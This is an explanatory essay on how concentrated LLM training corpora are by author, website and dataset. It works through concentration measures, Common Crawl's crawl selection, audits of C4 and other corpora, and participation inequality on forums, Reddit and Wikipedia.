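# Do a Few Writers Dominate Language Model Training Data? Evidence, Consequences and Documentation

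## Training corpora and how to measure concentration in them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers build it by fitting billions of adjustable numbers to a large collection of writing called a training corpus. A corpus usually contains between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026). Some people wrote a great deal of that text and most people wrote little or none of it, which raises the question of whether a few writers dominate what the models learn from.

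A few writers want their work to influence language models. According to *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* in The American Scholar, the economist Tyler Cowen said in a Bloomberg column that he had begun to think of himself as writing for AI as well as for people, partly to increase his influence. *You Should Write More Online*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that much of the value of writing now lies in getting text into language models. *Writing For The AIs*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, expresses doubts. If a model simply averages over everything people have written about religion, one more essay on atheism is "a drop in the ocean".

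Whether a few writers dominate a corpus depends on whether one counts authors, domains, platforms, communities or datasets. A post that one person writes for a blog on blogspot.com shares its domain (the website's registered address) with the work of many other people. A platform, meaning a service that hosts other people's writing, may use one domain or several. The blogger also belongs to communities defined by language, country, trade or hobby, and the post probably entered the corpus as part of a dataset that someone else assembled. A corpus can come almost entirely from one dataset and still contain the writing of millions of people.

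### What goes into a corpus

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into common sequences of characters, called tokens, keeping frequent words whole and splitting rare ones. The distinct tokens it can produce make up the model's vocabulary. Tokens are the usual unit for measuring a corpus, but two tokenizers give different counts for the same page. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), who describe the training of a model called Soofi S in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, therefore treat the token counts on their sources' public description pages as approximations.

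Most tokens come from web crawls, which are automated copies of many web pages. The best-known crawl belongs to the non-profit Common Crawl. Stoltz and colleagues report that it holds over 300 billion pages, gains another 3 to 5 billion a month, and probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens. It leaves out pages behind a login, including much social media. It is also not a random sample of the pages that need no login. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that the crawler works outwards from a list of addresses that volunteers began in 2008, and that the resulting crawl favours wikis, news sites and blogs and is heavily weighted towards English.

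Developers then add collections that they want in cleaner or fuller form than the crawl provides. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists code repositories such as GitHub, digitized books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Forums are included through the crawl and sometimes added separately. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) mentions Reddit among the sources that the makers of early corpora chose by hand.

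For most models nobody outside the company knows the proportions. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, because the institute published its data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, break down a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens as follows:

| Collection | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 6.89% |
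| Mathematical web pages | 2.56% |
| Papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

This is the corpus for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Olmo 3's developers then trained it on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. The last stage, post-training, turned the model into an assistant. In post-training, developers show the model good answers to imitate, give it pairs of better and worse answers, and reward it for solving problems. Different people supply the text at different stages, so a writer's share of the data is meaningful only if the stage is specified.

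A writer's share of a corpus also depends on whether one counts a text once or each time the model trains on it. Droste and colleagues assembled about 16.35 trillion tokens for the first training phase of Soofi S. With the planned repetitions, the total came to 23.05 trillion, and one collection of German web pages was to be used 8.4 times. Counting repetitions gives a better measure of what the model trains on but a worse measure of who wrote the material.

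### The measures

Suppose a corpus has $T$ tokens and $n$ contributors, and contributor $i$ supplied $t_i$ of the tokens. That contributor's share is

$$s_i = \frac{t_i}{T}.$$

A contributor's share of a corpus is a source share if the contributor is a domain or collection, and an author share if the contributor is a person. The top-$k$ share is the sum of the $k$ largest shares. It is easy to understand, but it does not reflect how the remaining text is divided among the other contributors.

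The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, takes in all the contributors. Rank them from smallest to largest and write $s_{(i)}$ for the share at rank $i$. Then

$$G = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,s_{(i)} - \frac{n+1}{n}.$$

$G$ is 0 when everyone contributes equally and $1 - 1/n$ when one contributor supplies everything. Researchers who study AI search engines use it to measure how concentrated citations are in a few domains. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports it alongside the top share. Baidu's Chinese answers had a Gini coefficient of 0.895 and took 27.1% of their sources from one domain, compared with 0.500 and 6.6% for Google's Chinese answers.

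The two measures agree in that comparison, but the Gini coefficient measures only evenness, so five equal sources score the same as five million equal sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found, for example, that Gemini and Grok spread their citations more evenly over domains than traditional search engines did but drew on fewer sources overall.

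The sum of squared shares avoids the problem:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2.$$

Economists know it as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and often multiply it by 10,000. It has a handy interpretation. Pick a token at random, put it back, and pick again; $H$ is the chance that both tokens come from the same contributor. Its inverse is the effective number of contributors,

$$N = \frac{1}{H}.$$

If $n$ contributors have equal shares, then $H = 1/n$ and $N = n$. If the shares are unequal, $N$ is the number of equally large contributors that would give the same concentration. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) applies a version of this measure to news. It calculates the probability that two outlets, picked at random from two different answers by the same system, are the same, and takes the reciprocal to get an effective number of outlets.

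These measures are not interchangeable. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of which brands chatbots recommend, gives the example of ten brands, one with 70% of the total and nine that split the rest equally. The Gini coefficient is 0.60 and $H$ is 0.50, which makes the effective number 2. If four brands instead have 25% each and the other six have nothing, the Gini coefficient is still 0.60, but the effective number doubles to 4 and the top share falls from 70% to 25%.

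For the six collections in Olmo 3, the effective number comes to about 1.66. Even that depends on where one draws the lines. The mathematical web pages also come from Common Crawl, and if one folds them into it the figure drops to 1.56. By dataset, then, this corpus is close to having a single supplier. By domain it is nothing of the kind, since a crawl breaks up into millions of websites. Wettig and colleagues looked at a cleaned sample of Common Crawl with 200 billion tokens and found 18,500 domains with more than a thousand documents each, plus 14.7 million smaller ones. (They use "domain" mainly in another sense common in the field, for a category of text such as a topic or a format, and speak of "URL domains" when they mean websites.)

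### A corpus of 1,000 tokens

The effect of the unit is easier to see in a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 tokens, where one author wrote 200 tokens and 800 other authors wrote one each.

Counted by author, the top share is 20%. The sum of squares is $0.2^2 + 800 \times 0.001^2 = 0.04 + 0.0008 = 0.0408$, so the effective number $N$ is about 24.5, although there are 801 authors. Nearly all of $H$ comes from the one prolific author. Replacing the 800 small authors with a million even smaller ones would barely raise $N$, which could never pass 25 because the 0.04 would remain. The Gini coefficient is only 0.20, which suggests near equality. It is low because 800 of the 801 authors have equal shares.

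We can also group the same tokens by where they appeared. The prolific author could have a personal website while everyone else posts on a single platform. The other 800 could instead spread themselves evenly over four platforms, or all 801 authors could post on one platform.

| What one counts | Contributors | Top share | Gini | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 801 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.0408 | 24.5 |
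| Personal site and one platform | 2 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Personal site and four platforms | 5 | 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 5 |
| One platform for everyone | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The corpus is the same in every row. In the second row, the dominant contributor changes from the prolific author to a platform on which nobody wrote more than one token. In the last row, one contributor accounts for the whole corpus, but the Gini coefficient is 0 because there are no other contributors to compare it with.

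The top share of 20% also appears twice, with effective numbers of 24.5 and 5, which are close to the two extremes. If the largest share is 0.2, $H$ is at least $0.2^2 = 0.04$. It is at most 0.2, because no share exceeds 0.2 and the shares add up to 1. The effective number can therefore be anywhere from 5 to 25, so reporting only the top share leaves a fivefold range of possible values.

If each author writes on only one domain, grouping authors by domain can't lower measured concentration, because $(a+b)^2$ is never smaller than $a^2 + b^2$. But one author's work can appear on many domains. When two hundred newspapers print the same news-agency report, counting by domain gives two hundred suppliers, while counting by author gives one. Domain figures can therefore overstate or understate the concentration of authors, so they aren't a reliable upper limit on it.

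Which row to use depends on the concern. The platform figures matter if a platform might block crawlers or start charging for access, while the author figures matter if the worry is that a model picks up one person's opinions or turns of phrase.

### Overall share, conditional share and influence

The shares so far are overall shares, or fractions of the whole corpus. But people ask models about particular subjects, usually in one language. A conditional share is a contributor's fraction of the text on one subject or in one language.

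Suppose 50 of the toy corpus's 1,000 tokens are about chess, and the prolific author wrote 40 of those while ten other people wrote one each. This author's conditional share on chess is 80%, and the effective number of authors on chess is about 1.6, compared with 24.5 for the whole corpus. Even someone with one token in the entire corpus can have a conditional share of 100% on a subject if nobody else wrote about it.

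Soofi S was trained partly on Genios, a licensed German press archive that makes up 1.3% of the first training phase. All German text makes up 7.2% of that phase, so Genios supplies about 18% of the German. How concentrated that is depends on whether we count collections, archives or journalists. Genios is one licensed collection, but according to Droste and colleagues it combines 916 newspaper and trade-press archives containing 193 million articles, and an unknown number of journalists wrote them.

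Influence is a different kind of quantity. It is the change in a model's behaviour that would follow from removing a text from the training data. Write $f(D)$ for some measurable behaviour of a model that developers trained on corpus $D$, for example how often it answers a certain question correctly, and $D \setminus A$ for the corpus without author $A$'s text. Then

$$I(A) = f(D) - f(D \setminus A).$$

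Unlike authors' shares of a corpus, which sum to 100%, their influences on a model need not sum to any fixed total. If only two authors explain an obscure fact, removing either one's text may change nothing, while removing both would leave the model without it. For the same reason, an author whose text thousands of others have paraphrased may have little measurable influence, while the only person to document a rare software bug may have a lot, at least on questions about that bug.

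The drop-in-the-ocean argument in *Writing For The AIs* assumes that models weigh all text equally, so that a writer's influence is proportional to their share of the training data. That is an empirical claim, and developers do not act as if it were true. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer material out of Olmo 3's pretraining partly because such data tends to have an outsized effect on evaluation results. Testing the claim directly is expensive because, by definition, measuring a text's influence requires retraining the model without it. One complete training run of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a cost its developers put at \$2.75 million. Repeating that for each writer is impractical, so researchers use smaller models and approximations.

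### Why hardly anyone measures author share

Author share would answer the question most directly, but published figures for it are rare, mainly because a crawled page comes with an address but seldom with a reliable author's name. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, distributes a large corpus of PDF text called FinePDFs. Each document in it has 23 fields, including the web address, a date, the language, the token count and several quality scores, but no field for the author.

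To study who is behind English-language websites, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, had to rely on what the sites' creators wrote about themselves. They searched Common Crawl for pages with addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio", and collected 10.3 million websites. A classifier then sorted the ambiguous cases into individuals and organizations. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organizations. Even a perfect label for one of these sites would not identify a writer, because hundreds of people may have written a company's or a newspaper's pages. The dataset also excludes sites without an "about" or "bio" page.

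Many web pages name an author in their code. According to PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data*, "author" is one of 31 machine-readable properties that each appear on more than 10 million domains. But corpus builders usually discard this information. The Olmo 3 pipeline, for example, strips out a page's HTML, the code that holds such labels, and keeps the readable text. A researcher could go back to the original pages for the labels, but would then have to decide how far to trust them.

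Automatically extracted author names probably can't be trusted very far. *Author Unknown* (Hatwar, Partridge and colleagues, 2024) tested five software packages for extracting authors' names, along with its own model, on 754 news articles in ten languages. It judged two packages, Go-readability and Trafilatura, the most consistent, but every package's results varied widely between languages. News should be easy because newspapers print bylines, but the annotators found articles with several authors or none, articles by news agencies, bloggers who used only a username, and names that appeared only in an image. Forum posts and product reviews are likely to be harder. Even a correct name doesn't reliably identify a person, because one writer may use several pseudonyms and two writers may share a name.

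Current disclosure rules would not fill the gap either. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which tracks what developers disclose about pretraining, includes an indicator for data composition. A developer meets it by giving the proportions of categories such as news, social media, e-commerce and code, but even accurate proportions don't show how many people wrote the text.

Language models may eventually help identify authors whose names are missing from a corpus. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest current models can identify the author of a single text, in tests on scientific papers, private reviews and Reddit comments from which the researchers had removed bylines and other direct clues. Attributing billions of pages would be much harder than attributing a few texts, and a model can presumably recognize only people whose writing appears in its training data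 in some quantity. An estimate of author share based on this method might therefore find the prolific writers and miss everyone else, which would make a corpus look more concentrated than it is.

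## Which websites supply the text

Crawled pages come with web addresses, so researchers can add up how much text each website supplies. The totals depend on how much people publish on each site and which pages the crawler fetches.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

In August 2023, Common Crawl's database held 25 billion web addresses, but a monthly crawl fetched only about 3 billion pages, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). The paper draws on interviews with the organization's director and main crawl engineer. The director thought a crawl ten times larger would be worse, because it would reach further into low-ranked pages and pick up more junk.

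For years the organization relied mostly on lists of addresses that other companies donated. As the donations dwindled it automated the choice, and since 2017 it has ranked domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a domain from all the others. Write $d(y,x)$ for the smallest number of links one has to follow to get from domain $y$ to domain $x$. The harmonic centrality of $x$ is

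$$C(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}.$$

A domain that links directly to $x$ adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no chain of links to $x$ adds nothing.

Suppose 100,000 domains link to a directory, and the directory links to a blog that has no other incoming links. The directory scores 100,000. The blog scores 1 for the directory and 1/2 for each of the 100,000 domains, or 50,001 in all. Another blog, with links from ten sites that have no incoming links themselves, scores 10. A single link from a well-connected site can therefore raise a site's score more than many links from obscure ones.

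Common Crawl calculates one score per domain and gives it to all of that domain's pages. It then raises the scores of new pages and pages it has not fetched for a while. The minimum score a page needs depends on the month's quota. A domain with a high score is more likely to appear in a given crawl, and the crawler fetches more of its pages.

Common Crawl favours the same domains month after month. Baack reports that around half of the addresses in a monthly crawl had been in an earlier one, partly because sites such as Wikipedia always score high. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, compared centrality rankings up to about 15 months apart and found rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer who combines many monthly crawls therefore gets the favoured sites repeatedly,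 often with the same pages, unless they remove the duplicates.

It is harder to say how much centrality concentrates the text. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the available pages. It reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) when it took the most central websites first, compared with 422 when it took websites in random order. The real crawler also favours new pages, so centrality may have a weaker effect there. For most hosts (full site names, such as en.wikipedia.org), the crawler already fetches nearly every address on its list, so centrality has little effect on which pages it fetches from them.

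Common Crawl covers some hosts thinly. Ostendorff estimated that one crawl in 2024 left out 58 million known pages that a quality filter (a classifier that predicts how useful a page is for training) would have kept. A disproportionate share of these pages were from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. Hosts ending in .uk had 23% of the missing pages but made up 6.1% of hosts. The estimate depends on the unfetched pages on a host being similar to the fetched ones, which nobody has checked, but it suggests that some large publishers supply much less text than they have put online.

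Ostendorff instead proposes fetching three pages from each host, scoring them with a classifier, and crawling deeply only where the scores are high. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The classifier's scores would then largely determine which websites supply the text, and Ostendorff warns that languages, regions and kinds of writing that score poorly could make up a smaller share of the data.

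Some large sites are missing from Common Crawl because their owners block it. Facebook and other big social media platforms have long done so, and according to Baack, a growing number of rights holders, including the New York Times, now block it from most or all of their pages. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and the evidence on how Common Crawl chooses pages doesn't show how those companies choose theirs.

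### The audits of C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the corpus with the best-documented websites. Google researchers made it by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and used it to train the model T5. Dodge, Sap and colleagues recreated and examined it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). It has 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents. (Their introduction mistakenly says 365 million domains.) Olmo 3's pretraining mix is 38 times as large, so C4 is evidence about an earlier generation of models.

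The website with the most tokens was patents.google.com, Google's patent search, which surprised the researchers. Another patent site, patents.com, was in the top ten. The 25 largest also included Wikipedia, several newspapers, publishers of scientific journals, the document-sharing site Scribd and the investment site Fool.com. Few of them were among the 25 most visited websites at the time, since a site can hold a lot of text, such as long patents, without having many readers.

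Some of the patent text in C4 is machine translation, because Google translates foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English. That fraction is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, since many of those offices also let applicants submit their own translations.

The Washington Post published a fuller list in April 2023. The Allen Institute for AI first gave the Post's reporters the 1,000 largest domains. These held only about 8% of the tokens, so the reporters obtained all 15.7 million domains, as they explain in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. They merged the mobile and language versions of each site, so en.wikipedia.org and en.m.wikipedia.org both counted as wikipedia.org. Friedman's *AI models have more than likely been trained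 on your website* lists the three largest sites as Google's patent search, Wikipedia and Scribd. The Post's list also included b-ok.org, which offered pirated e-books until the US Justice Department seized it.

The Post let readers look up any site, and several people published what they found. Willison (2023), in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, gives the figures for simonwillison.net, a well-known personal blog about software. Tietze (2023), in *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset*, looked up the Post itself, a personal site and a discussion forum about note-taking. CryptoSlate looked up the US financial regulator and a forum about Bitcoin. Dividing their token counts by C4's 156 billion gives these shares:

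| Rank in C4 | Website | Tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | washingtonpost.com | 55 million | 0.035% |
| 39 | sec.gov | 36 million | 0.023% |
| 780 | bitcointalk.org | 6.1 million | 0.0039% |
| 106,350 | forum.zettelkasten.de | 190,000 | 0.00012% |
| 106,649 | simonwillison.net | 189,767 | 0.00012% |
| 328,137 | christiantietze.de | 71,000 | 0.00005% |

The eleventh-largest of 15.7 million sites supplied only about one token in 2,800. Matching that would take nearly 300 blogs the size of Willison's.

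### How large is the largest site?

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which compares ten corpora, gives the share of C4 that comes from its top domain as "less than 0.05%", but applies this figure to two different domains. In the paper's list of main findings, www.nytimes.com, the most common source by page count, supplies less than 0.05% of C4's web pages. The detailed discussion, alongside a chart of tokens, gives the same limit for patents.google.com.

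The limit on pages is plausible and would mean that C4 has fewer than about 182,000 pages from the New York Times. The limit on tokens looks too low. In C4, 0.05% of the tokens is 78 million, so each of the ten sites above washingtonpost.com would need to have between 55 and 78 million, for a total of less than 780 million.

The other figures are inconsistent with the 0.05% limit. The 1,000 largest domains hold about 8% of C4, or 12.5 billion tokens. A smooth curve through the sites at ranks 11, 39 and 780 gives roughly 10.7 billion tokens for ranks 11 to 1,000. That leaves about 1.8 billion for the top ten, more than twice what the limit would allow. This estimate is rough, because 8% is a rounded figure and the Post's merging of subdomains may have changed some sites' ranks. If the intended limit was 0.5%, however, the figures would be consistent.

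Allowing for rounding, the ten largest sites together hold between 0.7% and 1.7% of C4, and no single site can hold much more than 1%. The effective number of websites is therefore in the thousands or tens of thousands. The range is wide because the calculation squares each site's share, so the result depends heavily on the unknown size of the patent site.

### The long tail

No single website dominates C4, but some supply much more text than others. Elazar and colleagues calculated how many tokens the sites at various ranks supply in C4 and in two other English-language corpora from Common Crawl, OSCAR and mC4-en (the English part of a multilingual successor to C4). The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

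| Corpus | Domains | Median tokens per domain | 99th percentile | Mean | Most that the smallest 75% of domains can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.7 million | 964 | 137,117 | 9,800 | 13% |
| OSCAR | 15.4 million | 1,351 | 440,577 | 30,900 | 6% |
| mC4-en | 62.2 million | 1,448 | 477,951 | 43,500 | 5% |

Half the sites in C4 supply fewer than a thousand tokens each, about two pages of print. The last column comes from the quartiles: a quarter of the sites have at most 264 tokens each, the next quarter at most 964 and the third quarter at most 3,886. Even if every site had the maximum for its quarter, these three quarters would hold only 20 billion tokens. At least 87% of the corpus must therefore come from the remaining quarter, which still contains 3.9 million sites.

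The same quartiles imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.67 for C4's domains, and the true value is probably much higher. The coefficient is high mainly because millions of websites supply almost no text. The effective number of sites is still at least in the thousands.

Willison's blog illustrates both facts. With 189,767 tokens, it is above the 99th percentile and has almost 200 times as much text as the median site, but it makes up only about a millionth of the corpus.

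The more recent sample of Common Crawl that Wettig and colleagues examined has a similar distribution. Only about one domain in 800 (18,500 in total) has more than a thousand documents, though this count doesn't measure how much of the text those domains hold.

*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides statistics on the domains in 96 Common Crawl snapshots before any filtering, so anyone can now follow particular websites over time without processing the crawls from scratch. It also provides standardized lists of the web addresses in C4, in RefinedWeb (the corpus behind the Falcon models) and in the multilingual corpus CulturaX. Comparing these lists with the crawl statistics would show which sites gain or lose share between the crawl and the finished corpus.

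### Corpora with one large source

C4 has no dominant website, but that isn't true of every corpus, even when the text comes from the same crawler. In mC4-en, which includes pages that Common Crawl collected up to August 2022, Elazar and colleagues found that google.com supplied over 5% of the documents. That is almost 200 million pages, about a thousand times the limit they give for the New York Times in C4. Google.com's share of tokens could be quite different if its pages are unusually short or long.

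They also report that more than 12% of the documents in RedPajama come from arxiv.org. RedPajama is an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. *RedPajama* (2024) lists its seven sources: Common Crawl, C4, GitHub, Wikipedia, books, arXiv and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

The 12% figure for arXiv can't be a share of documents, because 12% of RedPajama's 930 million documents would be 112 million, and arXiv held only a little over two million papers at the time. A share of tokens is more believable, but probably not a share of all RedPajama's tokens. RedPajama's domain count is within 10,000 of C4's, and the median site has 963 tokens in one and 964 in the other. Apparently only the C4 portion and a few other parts of RedPajama came with usable web addresses, and the 12% refers to those parts.

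If so, arXiv's text comes to about 21 billion tokens, or 2% of the whole corpus. That is still more than any website supplies to C4, because RedPajama's developers added arXiv as a collection instead of relying on a crawler to find its papers. Such decisions can increase a site's share more than incoming links can.

A crawl with a narrow target can be much more concentrated. The German Academic Web is an archive of university websites, which its crawler has collected twice a year since 2012 from a starting list of about 150 domains. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, turned 26 of its crawls into a dataset of 122 million documents and 314 billion tokens. They treated ordinary web pages (HTML) and PDF files separately:

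| | Web pages | PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 229.6 billion | 84.9 billion |
| Share of tokens from the eight largest hosts | 33.4% | 12.6% |
| Share of documents from the same hosts | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Hosts that together supply half the tokens | 37 | 162 |

The effective number of hosts for the web pages is at most 56. The largest host alone supplies 9.3% of the tokens from 0.09% of the documents. Its roughly 100,000 documents average more than 200,000 tokens, the length of a substantial book, while the median web page in the dataset has 337 tokens. Similarly, a classifier labelled only 0.3% of the web pages as Latin, but those pages hold 4.3% of the tokens.

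This concentration matters little in a corpus of trillions of tokens, but it could matter a great deal for German academic writing. Idahl and colleagues compared the German part of their dataset, RefinedGAW, with the German parts of FineWeb2 and FinePDFs, two large collections from Common Crawl. If a developer combined all three, RefinedGAW would supply 17% of the German tokens but 57% of those in documents that a classifier labels as academic research. The second figure would fall with a stricter test of which documents are in German. Either way, a few dozen university hosts could supply a large share of German academic writing despite their tiny share of the whole corpus.

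### A platform's share is not an author's share

The largest websites in these audits are large because they hold the work of many people. Patent applicants and their lawyers wrote the patents, volunteers wrote Wikipedia, and users upload the documents on Scribd. Someone who published 1,000 words a day on a personal site for 30 years would produce about 11 million words. That would be about 0.007% of C4, which would place the site among the 780 largest but give it only a fifth as much text as washingtonpost.com. The same words would make up about 0.0002% of Olmo 3's corpus.

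Websites of equal size can also have very different numbers of authors. The note-taking forum that Tietze looked up ranks only 299 places above Willison's blog in C4, with almost the same number of tokens. One person writes the blog and a community writes the forum, but an audit by domain doesn't show this difference.

The apparent size of a blogging platform depends on how the auditor treats subdomains. Blogspot gives each blog its own address, such as name.blogspot.com. Counting full host names, as Idahl and colleagues do, makes each blog a separate supplier, while counting registered domains combines them into one supplier, blogspot.com, which may then appear near the top of the list. A platform that puts writers' names after the slash, as in example.com/name, looks like one large supplier under either method.

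The sum of squared shares makes the difference exact. Let $s_j$ be the share of site $j$, and let $h_j$ be the chance that two tokens picked at random from that site have the same author. If each author writes on only one site, then

$$H_{\text{domains}} = \sum_j s_j^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{\text{authors}} = \sum_j s_j^2\,h_j.$$

A platform that supplies 5% of a corpus adds 0.0025 to the sum for domains, which by itself keeps the effective number of domains below 400. If 10,000 people each wrote an equal part of the platform's text, $h_j$ is 0.0001 and the platform adds only 0.00000025 to the sum for authors. But if one person wrote half of the text and thousands of others wrote the rest, $h_j$ is about 0.25 and the platform adds about 0.0006. That keeps the effective number of authors in the corpus below about 1,600, however many other people contributed. The audits of web addresses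 provide $s_j$, but finding $h_j$ requires counts of how much each person wrote on each site.

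## How much of a site or collection a few people write

On most websites where anyone can contribute, a small minority of users write most of the text. Researchers call this participation inequality. Studies of it rarely report $h_j$, the chance that two tokens from the same site have the same author, but they often report how much the most active users wrote, which puts a lower limit on it. If $m$ people wrote a fraction $q$ of a site's text, then

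$$h_j \ge \frac{q^2}{m},$$

because their squared shares have the smallest sum when they all wrote the same amount.

### The 90-9-1 rule

According to a popular rule of thumb, 90% of an online community's members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write nearly everything. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) tested this by counting the posts on four forums for people with drinking problems, depression, panic disorder or a smoking habit. Excluding paid moderators, the forums had 63,990 registered members and 578,349 posts. The most active 1%, or 641 people, wrote 73.6% of the posts. That figure mostly reflects the smoking forum, which had 89% of the posts. The top 1% wrote 75% of the posts there, but between 59% and 63% on the other three forums.

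The rest of the rule fits less well, since about 19% of the members posted at least once and 81% only read, compared with the 90% the rule predicts. Silent members don't matter for a corpus, because it contains none of their writing. Counting them raises the Gini coefficient but leaves the effective number of authors unchanged, because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum of squares. The 641 make up 5% of the 12,409 people who posted, and their posts limit the effective number to about 1,200.

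### Heavy tails

The amounts that people write have a heavy-tailed distribution: most people write very little, but a few write hundreds or thousands of times the average. The simplest model of this is a power law, in which the number of people who make $x$ contributions is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. If the exponent $\alpha$ is above 2, the most active fraction $p$ of the people make a share of the contributions equal to

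$$q = p^{(\alpha-2)/(\alpha-1)}.$$

An exponent of 2.16 gives the 80/20 rule, in which 20% of the people do 80% of the work. It implies that the top 1% do 53% of the work and the top 0.01% do 28%.

The result is very sensitive to the exponent. *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies* cites earlier estimates from 1.98 to 2.46 for popular social media platforms. At 2.46, the top 1% would write 23% of the posts, and at 2.1 they would write 66%. Below 2 the formula fails because the theoretical average is infinite. Counting what the most active people wrote is therefore much more reliable than estimating their share from a fitted exponent.

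Real communities often don't follow a pure power law. *Participation in wiki communities* (Tenorio-Fornés, Arroyo and Hassan, 2022) compared how well five distributions fit the number of edits per registered user, excluding bots (automated accounts), on 6,676 wikis. The wikis were hosted by Fandom, a company whose wikis cover topics such as Star Wars and Marvel. In 99.3% of them, a truncated power law fitted best or tied for best. This distribution multiplies the power law by $e^{-\lambda x}$, which makes extremely active contributors rarer. Extending a pure power law to the most active contributors would therefore tend to exaggerate how much a few people wrote. The study covers only wikis with at least 100 registered contributors, about 2% of Fandom's wikis.

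Twitter is even more unequal. *Census of Twitter users* reports that in South Korea, 10% of users posted 80% of the tweets and 20% posted 92%, while more than half posted hardly anything. The paper describes the distribution as closer to an exponential than to a power law. That can be true of only some of the users, because in an exponential distribution the top 20% would post just 52% of the tweets. Web crawls contain few tweets, so these figures matter mainly for developers who get them in some other way.

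### Why larger Reddit communities are more unequal

Reddit's users write in topical forums called subreddits. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues counted the comments in each subreddit for every month of 2021 (*Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, 2025). In an average month, about 10 million users commented in 200,000 subreddits. Across the site, 20% of those users wrote 84% of the comments, and about half wrote only one.

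Twenty percent of 10 million is still 2 million people. If those 2 million all wrote equal amounts, the effective number of commenters would be about 2.8 million. But a single account with 1% of the comments would bring that number below 10,000, however evenly everyone else wrote. The 84% figure is consistent with both cases.

Machado and colleagues also found that people comment more in larger subreddits. If $U$ people comment in a month, the number of comments is roughly

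$$C = U + 0.33\,U^{1.27}.$$

The formula includes the first term because the study counts only people who commented at least once. By this formula, a subreddit with 100 commenters gets about 2 comments per person, one with 10,000 gets about 5, and one with a million gets about 15.

In larger subreddits, the most active users write most of the extra comments. In small subreddits, 40% of the users might write 60% of the comments, whereas in large ones 20% or fewer often do. The Gini coefficient rises with the number of users and levels off in the largest subreddits.

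A larger group is more likely to include a few extremely active people, so Machado and colleagues ran two simulations to test whether chance could explain the pattern. In the first, they filled artificial subreddits with users whose comment counts they drew at random from the whole site. In the second, they kept each real user's comment counts but shuffled which subreddits the user belonged to. In both simulations, small and large communities had nearly the same distribution, except in the extreme tail. Real small and large communities differed throughout the distribution, so chance can't explain the pattern.

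They suggest three other causes but don't test them. Active users may attract replies that lead them to write more, Reddit's voting and reputation system may make prolific users more visible, and bots may be more common in large communities.

As a community grows, writing can become more unequal even though more people write most of the text, because their share of the membership can fall while their number rises. In a subreddit of 100 people, 40% is 40 people, while 20% of a million is 200,000.

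The study also counts comments, not words. A one-word reply counts as much as an essay, and some of Reddit's most prolific users post in a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The top 20%'s share of the words could therefore be higher or lower than 84%.

### Who writes Wikipedia

Most Wikipedia editors make very few edits. *Teams without teams* (2026) counted 1.95 million editors on 52,437 English articles about medicine and health. Around two thirds of them made one edit, and more than 90% made five or fewer. Even if everyone who made two to five edits had made five, that 90% would have made about a third of the 10.4 million human edits. The remaining tenth or so of the editors therefore made at least about two thirds.

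Models train on an article's text, and the number of edits a person makes doesn't show how much of that text they wrote. Writing a 1,000-word article in one sitting counts as one edit, while correcting 200 commas one at a time counts as 200. This difference was behind a 2006 dispute over who writes Wikipedia. Its founder, Jimmy Wales, pointed out that 2.5% of registered users had made half the edits. The programmer Aaron Swartz examined several articles and found that less active users had written much of the text.

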